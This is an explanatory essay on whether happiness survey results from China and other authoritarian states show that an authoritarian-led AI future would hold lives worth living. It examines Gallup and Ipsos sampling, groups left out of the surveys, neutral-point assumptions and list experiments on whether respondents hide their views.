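# Subjective wellbeing under authoritarian regimes as evidence about authoritarian futures

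## The argument and the measures it rests on

Subjective wellbeing is people's own account of how they judge and feel about their lives. The polling company Gallup has surveyed it across most of the world since 2005, and people in China and several other authoritarian states tend to say their lives are going fairly well. Some participants in debates about artificial intelligence treat these answers as evidence about the distant future. They argue that if a regime like China's came to lead the world with the help of advanced AI, people would probably still have tolerable lives, which would be far better than human extinction. Ranking possible futures from survey answers about the present requires several further claims, each of which depends on different evidence.

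### Two exchanges about happiness scores

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would follow if the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) became the dominant power in AI, and concludes that an American lead would be better. In a comment on the post, Arepo looked up China in the World Happiness Report, an annual ranking of countries by how their residents rate their own lives. China scored 5.921 out of 10 and came 68th of 147 countries, below Taiwan (6.669), the Philippines (6.107), South Korea (6.038) and Malaysia (5.955) but above Mongolia (5.833) and Indonesia (5.617). Arepo, who admitted to not having read the methodology, took this to mean that China does "ok".

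Joseph_Chu cited a more favorable result from the polling company Ipsos, whose 2023 happiness survey, the last to include China, ranked it first. Jack_S replied that Ipsos had surveyed people only online and so had missed the "bottom half" of the population, while the interviewers behind the World Happiness Report work by telephone and face to face. Joseph_Chu conceded the point. The missing people would mostly be poor farmers and migrant workers, who had gained much less from China's growth.

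Two years earlier, JoelMcGuire (2023), in *Has Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Changed Your Mind?*, had asked more bluntly how bad authoritarianism is if life satisfaction in China and Taiwan "isn't that different". McGuire put Taiwan's lead at about 0.7 points on a 0–10 scale, close to the 0.75 points in Arepo's figures. McGuire was discussing war over Taiwan, and wrote that if annexation by Beijing meant only a small dip in life satisfaction, it was unclear that the loss would be large enough to justify a war. McGuire found that possibility distressing. Another commenter, Jamie Elsey, raised several objections.

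### The argument in seven steps

Neither Arepo nor McGuire carried the reasoning from survey scores all the way to extinction. In full it goes like this:

1. People under authoritarian regimes report fairly good lives.
2. Their reports are truthful.
3. The scores lie above the neutral point, the score at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.
4. Life under the regime produces those scores.
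5. Contentment of this kind counts as wellbeing, even where the regime has shaped what people want and expect.
6. A regime equipped with advanced AI would treat people much as today's authoritarian regimes do.
7. So a future under such a regime would consist mostly of lives worth living, and would be much better than extinction.

Jack_S's remark about the online poll is an objection to step 1, since a sample without the rural poor cannot show what the Chinese population reports. Elsey raised a similar objection by asking about people held in camps. Elsey also thought that some 2,300 Chinese respondents, the sample in one round of the World Values Survey, could not represent 1.4 billion people. Elsey was mistaken at least about sampling error, which depends on how many people the pollster interviews and hardly at all on the size of the country. If individual answers have a standard deviation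 of about 2 points, a random sample of 2,300 gives the national average to within about 0.08 points. The World Happiness Report pools three years of interviews, usually at least 3,000 per country, to reduce this error further. The more serious problem is that some groups never get into the sample, and a larger sample would not fix this if it left out the same groups.

Elsey also asked how confident people in China are that they can give their true opinions. This is the challenge to step 2, and McGuire partly conceded it, saying that people in a totalitarian state may well be suspicious of surveys. McGuire also supposed that people in both countries use rating scales in similar ways. That would help in comparing the two countries, but it would not stop respondents from hiding their opinions out of fear.

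Most of their dispute was about step 4, whether the regime is responsible for the scores. McGuire had chosen China and Taiwan as the clearest natural experiment available because they share a language and culture but have different political systems. Elsey replied that comparing one country with one other proves little, because the two differ in many ways besides their governments, and Taiwan is under threat of invasion. McGuire answered that Taiwan is more satisfied than Japan and South Korea, which are similarly rich and democratic and less likely to be invaded. But this answer undermines the experiment, because if Taiwan outscores comparable democracies for reasons of its own, its lead over China doesn't cleanly measure how much authoritarian rule lowers satisfaction. Arepo added that China's lower income may explain part of its distance from the top of the ranking, but CCP rule may be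 one reason its income is lower. In that case, adjusting for income removes part of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

Elsey raised step 5 by asking how low people's aspirations had sunk and how well they could still imagine a flourishing life. On step 6, titotal objected in a comment on OscarD's post that the outlook of China's leaders has changed massively several times in the last century, so today's CCP is a poor guide to the long-term future. OscarD thought advanced AI might let rulers keep their values from changing, and also worried that a state might look after people less once their labour had lost its economic value, unless they kept some political power.

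The last step drew two kinds of criticism. Elsey held that the badness of authoritarian rule is not a question about life satisfaction. Someone who values political freedom for its own sake can accept every survey figure and still reject the conclusion. David_Althaus worried about extreme suffering, which a national average can hide. Althaus and colleagues had surveyed people in several countries on whether wrongdoers deserve unbearable pain forever, and about 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed such statements, against 10–14% of Americans. The researchers had cut their online sample from 2,980 to 1,084 people, largely to remove careless answers, and Althaus called surveys of this kind notoriously unreliable. Even if the survey is unreliable, a regime could keep most of its subjects content while tormenting a minority, and the majority's scores would look the same.

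Neither Arepo nor McGuire addressed step 3. Both compared China with other countries, and neither gave a score below which a life is not worth living.

### What the survey questions measure

The World Happiness Report ranks countries by answers to one question, the Cantril ladder. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst. Respondents then say which step they feel they stand on at present. Their answer is a life evaluation, a rating of life as a whole. Life satisfaction questions also produce life evaluations, but respondents say directly how satisfied they are.

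Affect is the pleasant or unpleasant feeling of a moment or a day. Interviewers typically ask whether the person felt enjoyment, or worry, during much of the previous day, and accept only a yes or a no. A person's affect and life evaluation can differ. For example, a migrant worker who has just doubled the family's income may choose a high step on the ladder after a day of exhaustion and worry. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by life evaluations because these vary more between countries and reflect the circumstances of a whole life, whereas emotions reflect the events of the day. That is a sensible reason when the aim is to compare national policies, but affect is the closer measure for someone who thinks a future is good because of how it feels to live in it.

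There is also some doubt about what people have in mind when they answer. According to Lund University, researchers who tested the ladder question on 1,500 adults in the UK found that it often made people think of wealth and power. The British experiment cannot show whether Chinese respondents read the question the same way, but if they do, their scores would partly reflect three decades of rising incomes.

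The choice of question and survey matters more than participants in either forum exchange acknowledged. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the ladder with life satisfaction across three large international surveys. In the Gallup World Poll, the source of the World Happiness Report's data, countries rank in nearly the same order on both questions, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean identical order). In the Global Flourishing Study, which covers 22 countries, the correlation was below 0.6, and Egypt ranked near the top on life satisfaction and near the bottom on the ladder. Even on an identical life satisfaction question, African countries averaged 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's poll, more than twice the gap between China and Taiwan.

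These discrepancies differ by cultural region, so they may partly cancel out in a comparison of China with Taiwan, but they do not cancel out in step 3, which compares China's score with a fixed threshold on the scale. An error of a point or two could move a country's score across that threshold without changing its rank among its neighbours.

### Which governments count as authoritarian

An authoritarian regime is a government that citizens cannot remove through free and fair elections. Researchers often classify countries using a four-class scheme based on data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg that relies on assessments by thousands of country experts. Our World in Data's *Political regime* (2026) describes the classes. In a closed autocracy, citizens cannot choose the head of government or the legislature in multi-party elections. An electoral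 autocracy holds such elections, but without the freedoms of speech and association that would make them meaningful. An electoral democracy holds free and fair multi-party elections. A liberal democracy also has equality before the law, protection of individual and minority rights, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes China as a closed autocracy, and Russia, Kazakhstan and India as electoral autocracies. It counts 92 autocracies with 74% of the world's population, though the number could be anywhere from 84 to 105 depending on how countries near the dividing line are classed. A category this wide is a problem for the argument, because satisfaction in India, where opposition parties win elections, is weak evidence about life under a regime that permits no opposition. The classification also complicates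 Arepo's comparison, because two of the six neighbours on the list, the Philippines and Indonesia, are themselves classed as autocracies (Indonesia only just).

### What "worth living" means, and how much the argument proves

A life is worth living, in the sense used here, if its wellbeing is above the neutral point. Theories of wellbeing differ on what this requires. For a hedonist, pleasant experience must outweigh unpleasant experience over the whole life. For a desire theorist, the person must get enough of what they want. On an objective-list theory, things such as knowledge, friendship and freedom make a life better whether or not the person cares about them, so a cheerful subject of a dictatorship may lack goods that a questionnaire about feelings would not measure.

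The ladder has no marked neutral point. Its 0 is the worst life the respondent can imagine, which could be much worse than never having lived, and the wording does not make 5 the point of indifference. Everything in step 3 therefore depends on a value for the neutral point that comes from outside the survey.

That number also determines whether the argument can support only the weak conclusion that an authoritarian future would be better than nothing, or the strong one that it would be nearly as good as a future led by a democracy. Showing that an authoritarian future would be "much better than extinction" doesn't establish the strong conclusion, because a future with trillions of slightly good lives might be enormously better than an empty one and still be worth a small fraction of what a democracy would have achieved.

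If Arepo's scores measure wellbeing accurately and Taiwan can stand in for the democratic future, the comparison still depends on where the neutral point lies. With the neutral point at 2, the average life in China is 3.9 points above neutral and the average life in Taiwan is 4.7 above, so China's surplus is 84% of Taiwan's. With the neutral point at 5, the surpluses are 0.9 and 1.7, and China's falls to 55% of Taiwan's. At 6, the average life in China is below neutral, and even the weak conclusion is in doubt. McGuire's remark that the two countries are not that different therefore settles little, because the same gap of 0.75 points is small if the neutral point is 2 and serious if it is 5. The strong conclusion also requires that democracies have no large advantage that today's averages leave out, such as a better chance of noticing and correcting their moral mistakes.

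Which conclusion is right matters to people debating whether to race China to advanced AI. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2025, challenged those who take it as given that American-led artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) would be better. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* (2026) raised the question again, partly on the grounds that a party obsessed with keeping power might be quicker to stop an AI that escaped control.

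Suppose extinction has a value of 0, a democratic-led future 1, and an authoritarian-led future v. If racing moves ten percentage points of probability from the authoritarian future to the democratic one, the gain is 0.1 × (1 − v). If v is 0.9, the gain is 0.01, and an extra extinction risk of little more than one percentage point, from haste or from war, would cancel it. If v is 0.1, the gain is 0.09, and racing could be worthwhile at a risk many times higher. If v is negative, meaning the authoritarian future is worse than extinction, even more risk would be justified. Arepo made the same point, arguing that even if the Chinese government is worse for welfare than most liberal democracies, the harm from raising global tensions to stop it could be greater than the benefit.

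The calculation simplifies the real choice. A contributor to *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to …*, another Effective Altruism Forum thread, noted that who leads matters only if engineers at least partly succeed in making AI follow human values. The democratic side of the comparison can also change. Nord and colleagues report that in 2025 the United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years, though they still class it as an electoral democracy. Someone replying to the LessWrong question observed that policymakers rarely choose between American and Chinese AI, and more often choose whether China gets there three to six months after the United States or six to twelve.

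## What people in authoritarian states report, and whom the surveys miss

The first step of the argument, that people under authoritarian regimes report fairly good lives, is true of some authoritarian states but badly wrong about others. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the main chapter of the latest World Happiness Report, ranks 147 countries by their average ladder scores for 2023–2025. The table gives its figures for eight states that V-Dem classes as autocracies, with the United States and Taiwan for comparison. The last column gives the 95% confidence range for each country's rank.

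| Country | Ladder score (0–10) | Rank | Likely range of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 6.821 | 21 | 12–31 |
| Saudi Arabia | 6.817 | 22 | 12–31 |
| *United States* | 6.816 | 23 | 12–30 |
| *Taiwan* | 6.714 | 26 | 18–41 |
| Kazakhstan | 6.633 | 33 | 24–43 |
| Vietnam | 6.428 | 45 | 36–55 |
| China | 6.074 | 65 | 61–80 |
| Russia | 5.834 | 79 | 70–86 |
| Myanmar | 4.287 | 129 | 118–133 |
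| Afghanistan | 1.446 | 147 | 147 |

The Emirates and the United States are 0.005 points apart, far too little for a survey to detect, and Kazakhstan is almost level with Taiwan. Afghanistan, the lowest-scoring country in the world, is 5.4 points below the Emirates, which is about 85% of its distance from Finland, the highest (7.764). Afghanistan is an extreme case, but Myanmar is also 2.5 points below the Emirates, and Egypt is lower than Myanmar at 3.862. Democracies vary widely too. Costa Rica scores 7.439, while Botswana, where voters removed the governing party in 2024, scores 3.464.

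Anyone using these scores to predict life under a future authoritarian regime therefore has to decide which regime it would resemble. Participants in the forum exchanges chose China because they thought it was the most likely to lead in AI. That is reasonable, but the whole inference then depends on one country's data.

China's score has risen from 5.921 to 6.074 since Arepo looked it up, and its gap with Taiwan has narrowed from 0.75 points to 0.64. China now ranks just above South Korea (6.040) and Malaysia (6.005), which were both ahead of it a year earlier. The change in order means little, because differences this small are well within the margin of error.

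Reported wellbeing in authoritarian states has also moved in opposite directions over the longer term. Helliwell and colleagues list China, Vietnam, Nicaragua and Togo among the countries with big gains since 2006–2010. Over the same period, scores fell by more than a point in Venezuela, Egypt, Jordan and Yemen, and furthest of all in Afghanistan.

### Daily feelings and the spread of answers

Helliwell and colleagues measure positive affect by combining answers about laughter, enjoyment, and doing or learning something interesting, and negative affect by combining answers about worry, sadness and anger. Afghans report positive emotions less often than any other population and are among the five populations that report negative emotions most often, which is consistent with their low ladder scores.

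China's position is less clear. It is not among the ten countries with the most frequent positive emotions, which are all in Latin America, Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe. It is also not among the ten with the most frequent negative emotions, which are Afghanistan, Armenia, two Middle Eastern countries and six African ones. Daily life in China is evidently neither unusually cheerful nor unusually miserable, but these lists don't show where it falls between the two.

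Chinese people's ladder scores may not be a reliable guide to their feelings. Across countries, Helliwell and colleagues find that a doubling of national income per person is associated with a ladder score about 0.2 points higher, holding the other factors in their model constant, but they find no significant link between income and positive emotions. These correlations may not hold for any particular country. If they do hold for China, growth could have raised people's ladder scores without making them laugh or enjoy themselves more often. For a hedonist, China's rising score would then be weaker evidence of improving wellbeing than it appears.

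An average also doesn't show how many people are doing badly. Suppose Chinese answers roughly follow a bell curve around the average of 6.07, with a standard deviation of 2 points. About one respondent in ten would then choose step 3 or lower, which would correspond to more than 100 million adults in China. The real share could be higher or lower, and it can differ a lot between two countries with the same average.

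A national figure can combine groups in different situations, as Afghanistan's does. In 2023 interviews, Afghan women averaged 1.26 and men 1.63, the largest gap between the sexes in any edition of the World Happiness Report. In 2013 there was no significant gap. There are no newer figures because surveys were not feasible there in 2024 or 2025.

### How Gallup has surveyed China since 2023

The World Happiness Report's data for China now come from an online survey, like the Ipsos poll's data, which Jack_S trusted less. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026), Gallup's 2025 survey used face-to-face interviews in 93 countries and territories, telephone interviews in 46, and a web questionnaire only in China. The foundation, a British safety charity, places questions in the Gallup World Poll, so its report describes the same fieldwork that supplies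 the ladder scores.

The switch to the web coincided with Gallup's departure from China. On 4 November 2023, Reuters' *US consultancy firm Gallup pulling out of China* (2023) relayed a Financial Times report that Gallup was closing its offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. The company had operated in China since 1993 and told clients it would move some projects abroad and cancel others. The News International's *US consultancy Gallup withdraws from China* adds that strict Chinese rules on opinion surveys by foreign groups had long made public polling difficult.

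Gallup kept surveying China. Its *Country Data Set Details*, a register of its fieldwork, lists a web survey of 2,221 people that began eleven days after the news and ran until 23 December. Another 3,010 people answered in April and May 2025. Gallup found these respondents through commercial panels, whose members had signed up to take surveys. It set quotas for age, gender, region and education, and removed people who answered implausibly fast or gave the same answer to every item in a long list.

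Quotas can't fully turn an opt-in panel into a random sample, in which every adult in the covered population has a known chance of selection. Nobody knows the chance that a given Chinese adult will join a survey panel, so Gallup estimates it by combining the web responses with its own earlier surveys of China and modeling which kinds of people are more likely to be in the panel. It then gives more weight to respondents of the underrepresented kinds. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that the sample matches the population on age, gender, education, region and urban or rural residence.

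Weighting a web panel works if its members resemble the people they stand in for. A 60-year-old farmer who fills in web surveys has to represent other farmers of that age with similar schooling, including those who never go online. If the offline farmers are poorer or lonelier, the weights will not correct for the difference. Roughly a fifth of China's population does not use the internet. If these people's scores were on average a point lower than the weighting assumes, the true national average would be about 0.2 points below the published one.

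The earlier margin of 0.08 points assumed a random sample, so it doesn't apply to recent Chinese data. Uneven weights reduce the precision of the 2025 sample to that of about 1,650 equally weighted respondents, even without considering who joins a panel. Lloyd's Register Foundation warns against reading the resulting intervals as ordinary margins of error. Gallup's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a summary for general readers, nevertheless describes the rankings as based on nationally representative data and makes no exception for China.

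Surveys in democracies have sampling problems too. Gallup's median response rate in 2025 was 3% in Northern and Western Europe and 4% in the East Asian countries it surveys, most of them by telephone. People who agree to a long call from a stranger may differ from those who hang up. Comparing China with Taiwan therefore means comparing a self-selected web panel with a telephone survey that most people probably declined. Kazakhstan has some of the best data among the authoritarian states in the table. Gallup interviewed 1,000 people there face to face, in Kazakh and Russian, without excluding any region, and the median response rate in Central Asia was 58%. Kazakhstan's score of 6.633 is good evidence that a high average under an authoritarian regime doesn't have to come from online sampling.

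China's yearly figures also depend on fewer surveys than a three-year average suggests. Gallup lists no Chinese survey for 2022 or 2024, although its list dates from January 2025 and may be incomplete for 2024. If there was no 2024 survey, the score of 5.921 that Arepo quoted came from a single web survey in late 2023. The new score would then combine that survey with the 2025 one, and the 2025 average would have to be about 6.2. A rise of nearly 0.3 points in a year and a half could reflect a real improvement or a change in who was on the survey panels.

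### Why Ipsos put China first

If Ipsos and Gallup both recruited their Chinese respondents online in 2023, online sampling cannot fully explain why Ipsos ranked China first and the Gallup-based World Happiness Report placed it in the middle. Joseph_Chu conceded more than was necessary. However, Ipsos cautions that its respondents in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the population, whereas Gallup adjusts for education and for urban or rural residence. Jack_S's objection therefore still partly applies to Ipsos.

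The questions differ more than the samples do. Ipsos asked people how happy they were, taking all things together, and offered four answers: very happy, rather happy, not very happy and not happy at all. It ranked 32 countries by the share who chose either of the first two, which was 91% in China. A person who is rather happy can still choose step 5 or 6 on the ladder because a much better life seems possible. That person's answers would help put China first in the Ipsos ranking and in the middle of the ladder ranking.

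Adding up the top two answers also discards information. In one invented country, 10% of people are very happy, 80% rather happy and 10% not very happy. In another, 50% are very happy, 30% rather happy and 20% not very happy. The first country ranks higher on Ipsos's method, with 90% against 80%. If the four answers count as 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, the second ranks higher, averaging 3.3 against 3.0. A country where nearly everyone is moderately content scores very high on a measure like Ipsos's. If China is such a country, the two surveys agree more than their rankings suggest.

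The Ipsos result is useful to the argument about authoritarian futures mainly as evidence that relatively few connected, urban Chinese people call themselves unhappy. It does not show that their lives are better than lives in the Netherlands or the United States, or how the rural poor are doing. Whether respondents told either company the truth is a separate question.

### China's trend since 1990

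People in China were no more satisfied with their lives in 2010 than in 1990, although consumption per person roughly quadrupled over those two decades. The economist Richard Easterlin and colleagues combined several survey series in *China's Life Satisfaction, 1990–2010* (2012) and found that satisfaction followed a U shape. In the World Values Survey, average satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10 fell from about 7.3 in 1990 to about 6.5 around 2000, then partly recovered.

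Easterlin and colleagues attributed the fall largely to the breakup of the old state enterprises, which had given urban workers secure jobs, housing and health care. Unemployment rose sharply and the safety net broke down. Satisfaction declined in the bottom third of the income distribution and increased in the top third, making a fairly equal distribution of satisfaction much less equal. The Communist Party governed throughout the fall and the recovery, so satisfaction can vary considerably under a single regime.

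The size of the swing is uncertain, partly because successive surveys covered different parts of the country. According to Pew Research Center (2023), the 2007 round of the World Values Survey left out eight provincial units, including Sichuan, and covered areas with 85% of the population. The 2012 round covered 92% and the 2018 round 98%. Some of the change between rounds could therefore come from adding provinces where people were already more satisfied, or less satisfied, than elsewhere.

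The ladder data start in 2006, near the bottom of the U, and show a large improvement since then, but the survey method also changed. In 2006 Gallup interviewed 3,730 adults face to face, with extra interviews in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangzhou. The recent figures come from panel members who fill in a web form by themselves. People often answer differently when no interviewer is present, and panel members are a different group from the residents interviewers find at home. Incomes rose enormously over the period, so at least part of the gain is probably real, but nobody can say how much without running both methods side by side.

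Other recent evidence suggests that people in China are growing more pessimistic about the economy. In *Getting Ahead in Today's China* (2025), Alisky, Rozelle and Whyte compared national surveys from 2004 to 2023. The share of respondents who said their family's economic situation had improved over the previous five years fell from about 77% in 2014 to about 39% in 2023. Many also lost confidence that hard work is rewarded. These findings are hard to reconcile with China's ladder score, which rose between the last two editions of the World Happiness Report. Perhaps people judge their present life by what they already have, which is still far more than their parents had, while their expectations have stopped rising. If so, the scores could fall later. The long climb in China's scores, which an optimist about authoritarian rule might cite, came during a period of extraordinary growth, and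 the surveys cannot yet show how contentment holds up without it.

### Xinjiang, Tibet and people in detention

The groups treated worst in China are also among the hardest to survey. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports that Gallup left Tibet out of its 2025 sample, which excluded less than 1% of China's population. Xinjiang is not on the list of exclusions, but Gallup offered the questionnaire only in Chinese, so Uyghurs who do not read Chinese well could not have completed it. In India, by comparison, Gallup interviewed people in eleven languages.

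Uyghurs number nearly 12 million, or about 0.8% of China's population, so even a perfectly proportional sample of 3,010 people would include only about 25 of them. That is too few to estimate how Uyghurs rate their lives, and their answers would barely affect the national average. According to Pew Research Center, the World Values Survey left out Xinjiang and Tibet in both its 2012 round, which Elsey criticised, and its 2018 round.

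Gallup surveys only civilians aged 15 and over who live outside institutions, so it misses detainees wherever they are held, along with soldiers and patients in long-term care. Pollsters use similar definitions almost everywhere, and American surveys also omit the nearly two million people in the country's prisons and jails. The omission is more serious when a regime detains people for their religion or opinions, because the survey then misses the people whose lives the regime has damaged most.

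Surveys can also miss internal migrants. Gallup's face-to-face surveys skip dormitories and other group quarters, which in China would exclude many factory workers. Samples drawn from household registration records can miss people who have left their village without registering in the city. The web panel may cover migrants better, since a worker in a dormitory can answer on a phone, though it would reach young migrants with smartphones more easily than the elderly parents who stayed behind.

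### Migrant workers in the Gulf

In the Gulf monarchies, surveys could miss enough migrants to change the result. The World Happiness Report bases its scores on residents, whatever their citizenship, and migrants are a large share of adults in Saudi Arabia and most adults in the Emirates. A score of 6.8 might therefore reflect the answers of a comfortable minority of citizens and the foreigners interviewers managed to reach.

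Gallup's 2005 sample in Saudi Arabia covered only Saudis and Arab expatriates, which Gallup notes excluded nearly half of the adult population. The same rule excluded about a fifth of adults in Kuwait. Gallup has since opened its Gulf surveys to anyone who can complete a telephone interview in one of several languages. In Saudi Arabia in 2025 and the Emirates in 2023, these were Arabic, English, Hindi and Urdu. Kuwait's and Oman's surveys also offered Bengali, so a Bangladeshi construction worker could take part in his own language in Kuwait but not in Saudi Arabia. The surveys may also miss live-in domestic workers, who may not be free to take a long call.

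Some evidence suggests that the missing migrants matter less than feared. Helliwell and colleagues note that the 2018 World Happiness Report ranked countries separately by the happiness of their native-born and foreign-born residents, and the two rankings were essentially the same. Migrants may also compare their situation with what they left behind. But the foreign-born ranking included only migrants whom Gallup had interviewed, so it cannot settle how the others are doing.

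If a quarter of adults in Saudi Arabia were out of the survey's reach and averaged 5 (both numbers are invented for illustration), the country's true score would be about 6.4 instead of 6.8. It would fall from 22nd place to around 46th, near Vietnam, which would still be a respectable score. The Gulf is also a poor model of what authoritarian states generally do for their people, because its prosperity depends on many migrant workers who may not share in it equally.

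Surveys can also leave out questions. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation, in 2025 Gallup did not ask people in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia whether they had experienced discrimination because of their nationality or ethnic group, religion, skin colour, gender or disability. In Saudi Arabia it also did not ask whether the government cares about their wellbeing. Gallup did ask the ladder question, but without the others it is harder to check whether a group is badly treated despite a high average.

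### Regions and countries closed to pollsters

Some governments decide where interviewers may go. In 2023 Gallup left out Gorno-Badakhshan, a region in eastern Tajikistan with about 3% of the country's population, because the national security service had closed it to all surveys and field research. That year Gallup also excluded all of Karakalpakstan, which has 6% of Uzbekistan's population. Security forces had crushed protests in both regions in 2022. Uzbekistan's score of 6.283, higher than China's, may be slightly higher than it would have been if Gallup had included the region with the clearest grievance against the government.

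War also keeps surveys from reaching some people. Gallup surveyed Myanmar in 2025 by mobile phone and in Burmese, which made it difficult to reach ethnic minorities in areas where the army was fighting and the network was down. Surveys also exclude areas in democracies and in poor countries with armed conflicts, and these areas are often far larger. In Ethiopia, they held about 30% of the population. Missing regions therefore do not prove that a government is hiding something, but they bias the average upward if life there is worse than in the rest of the country.

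The 2026 ranking of 147 countries omits several authoritarian states, including North Korea, Eritrea, Turkmenistan, Cuba, Belarus and Syria. No independent organisation can survey North Korea's 26 million people, so outsiders depend heavily on interviews with those who have escaped, who probably had worse experiences or stronger objections to the regime than those who stayed. When Gallup surveyed Cuba in 2006, it covered only Havana and Santiago, home to about a third of the population.

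These countries have small populations compared with China's, so adding them would hardly change an average across everyone who lives under authoritarian rule. They matter more as examples of what such a regime can become. North Korea, which has no ladder score, has probably gone further than any other state in controlling what its people can say, read and do. A forecast based only on the countries in the table would draw on regimes open enough to let pollsters in, or at least to let their citizens answer a web survey.

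### How little a suffering minority changes the average

Suppose a survey leaves out a share *p* of the population. If the people surveyed average *m* and the people left out average *s*, the true national average is (1 − *p*) × *m* + *p* × *s*, so the published figure is too high by *p* × (*m* − *s*).

If the survey behind China's score of 5.92 in the earlier edition had left out 1% of the population, or 14 million people, with a true score of 2, the corrected average would be 5.88, about 0.04 points lower (0.01 × 3.92). The same correction to the current score would lower China from 65th place to 68th, well within the uncertainty of its rank. If the survey had missed a million people in detention who would all have answered 0, including them would lower the national average by about 0.004 points.

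Leaving a group out of a survey noticeably changes the country's average only if the group is large. If the missing people would have given a score of 2, leaving out 5% of the population produces an error of about 0.2 points, and leaving out 20% produces an error of 0.8. Missing political prisoners therefore could not distort a country's score noticeably, however badly the regime treated them, but poor coverage of the countryside or of migrants in the Gulf could.

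Better sampling would not solve this problem. If Gallup interviewed a representative set of detainees, the average would still be 5.88, and nobody could tell from that number whether 1% of the population was in agony or everyone was slightly less satisfied. Because the ladder stops at 0, a person at the bottom can lower the total by only about six points relative to the average person, even if their suffering is so intense that it should count for far more. People who have died are no longer surveyed, so a regime that killed its unhappiest subjects would raise its score.

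David_Althaus's worry about extreme suffering is therefore compatible with every figure in the table. A score of 6.07 is reasonable evidence of how most people in China rate their lives, allowing for the limits of a web panel. Evidence about the worst-off has to come from other sources, such as testimony from former detainees, leaked police records and satellite images of the camps.

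## Whether respondents hide dissatisfaction

Researchers would learn little from even a perfect sample if the people in it were afraid to answer honestly. Preference falsification means misstating one's views, in a survey or in public, out of fear or social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why communist governments in Eastern Europe looked secure until shortly before they fell. People who disliked these governments praised them in public, so each underestimated how many others felt the same way.

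Researchers studying whether people in China misreport their views have looked mainly at answers to political questions, and they disagree about how common misreporting is. The argument about authoritarian futures depends on whether people also exaggerate how well their own lives are going. There is less evidence on that, but most of it suggests they do not exaggerate much.

### How a list experiment works

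In a list experiment, people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell whether a person agreed with a particular one. Suppose a pollster wants to estimate support for the country's leader and splits the sample at random into two groups. The control group sees three harmless statements, on subjects such as sport or food, and agrees with 2.10 of them on average. The other group also sees "I support the leader", and agrees with 2.75 statements on average. Because the split was random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often. The extra 0.65 must therefore come from the fourth statement, which means that about 65% of people agree with it. If 92% say they support the leader when the pollster asks them directly, the estimate of falsification is the gap of 27 points.

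This protection makes the list estimate much less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, its margin of error is about 8 points, compared with about 1 point for a direct question to the same 2,000 people.

The method also assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others, and either assumption can fail. Answering "four" reveals that someone agrees with all four statements, so a frightened critic who agrees with only the three harmless ones may say "four" to look loyal. Researchers try to prevent this by choosing harmless statements so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them. But respondents who think the authorities are watching may still distrust the list, and the experiment will then miss some of the falsification.

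Carelessness can produce an error in the other direction. A person who picks a number at random from 0 to 3 will average 1.5, and one who picks from 0 to 4 will average 2.0. The longer list therefore raises careless respondents' average count by 0.5 whatever the extra statement is, as if 50% of them agreed with it. If 92% truly support the leader but half the sample answers at random, the experiment will estimate support at 71%, which is 21 points too low although nobody has lied. For an opinion that only 10% hold, the same carelessness would inflate the estimate to 30%. People who give the same number however long the list is instead pull every estimate toward zero.

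### List experiments in China

The political scientist Wenfang Tang put a list experiment into the World Values Survey's 2012–13 round in China, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face. He found a gap of only 4 points between the direct and list-based estimates of trust in the central government. With about 2,300 respondents, the margin of error allows for either no falsification or a gap of around 10 points. Critics also object that some of Tang's harmless statements were easy to check, such as going to a sports match every week, and that respondents in face-to-face surveys sometimes count on their fingers in front of the interviewer.

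Online experiments have produced larger gaps. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) estimated that respondents overstated their support for the regime by 16 to 22 points, and all four of its list experiments found some overstatement. Its respondents were younger, richer and more urban than the population. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, just after China removed the term limit on its presidency. It compared trust in the central government with trust in local government, and also asked about the change.

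The largest gaps between direct and indirect answers about the regime come from two online surveys that political scientists at the University of Southern California ran in China in June and November 2020. Each survey had about 2,000 respondents, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. When asked directly, about 95% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership. Among people who said they would not protest against the government, only 8% directly gave fear of the consequences as their reason. But in the list experiment, which hides individual answers, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear would keep them from protesting.

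*Do Citizens in Authoritarian Countries Censor Themselves?* (Dai 2014) provides a face-to-face counterpart to the oldest online result. Dai and nine students collected 906 questionnaires at 53 subway stations in Beijing. One group answered direct questions, and two others received the lists.

| Survey | Statement | Direct | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
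| Dai, 2013–14 | Political system suits China best | 72% | 53% | 20 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts central government | 90% | 77% | 14 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts local government | 72% | 67% | 5 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Supports removing the term limit | 60% | 37% | 23 |
| University of Southern California, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping | about 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 |
| University of Southern California, 2020 | China's system of government is best | 85–89% | just over 50% | about 35 |

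The California researchers describe their list estimates as upper bounds, since people who feared online surveillance might have hidden their opinions even in the list questions. But random answers would have the opposite effect, making a popular leader look less popular than he is. To test for carelessness, the researchers asked about hiking, travel and city life both directly and in a list, and about half the respondents gave inconsistent answers. Excluding these people barely changed the results, which suggests that carelessness was not the main cause of the gap. Still, because some answers may have been careless, the true figure could be higher or lower than the estimate.

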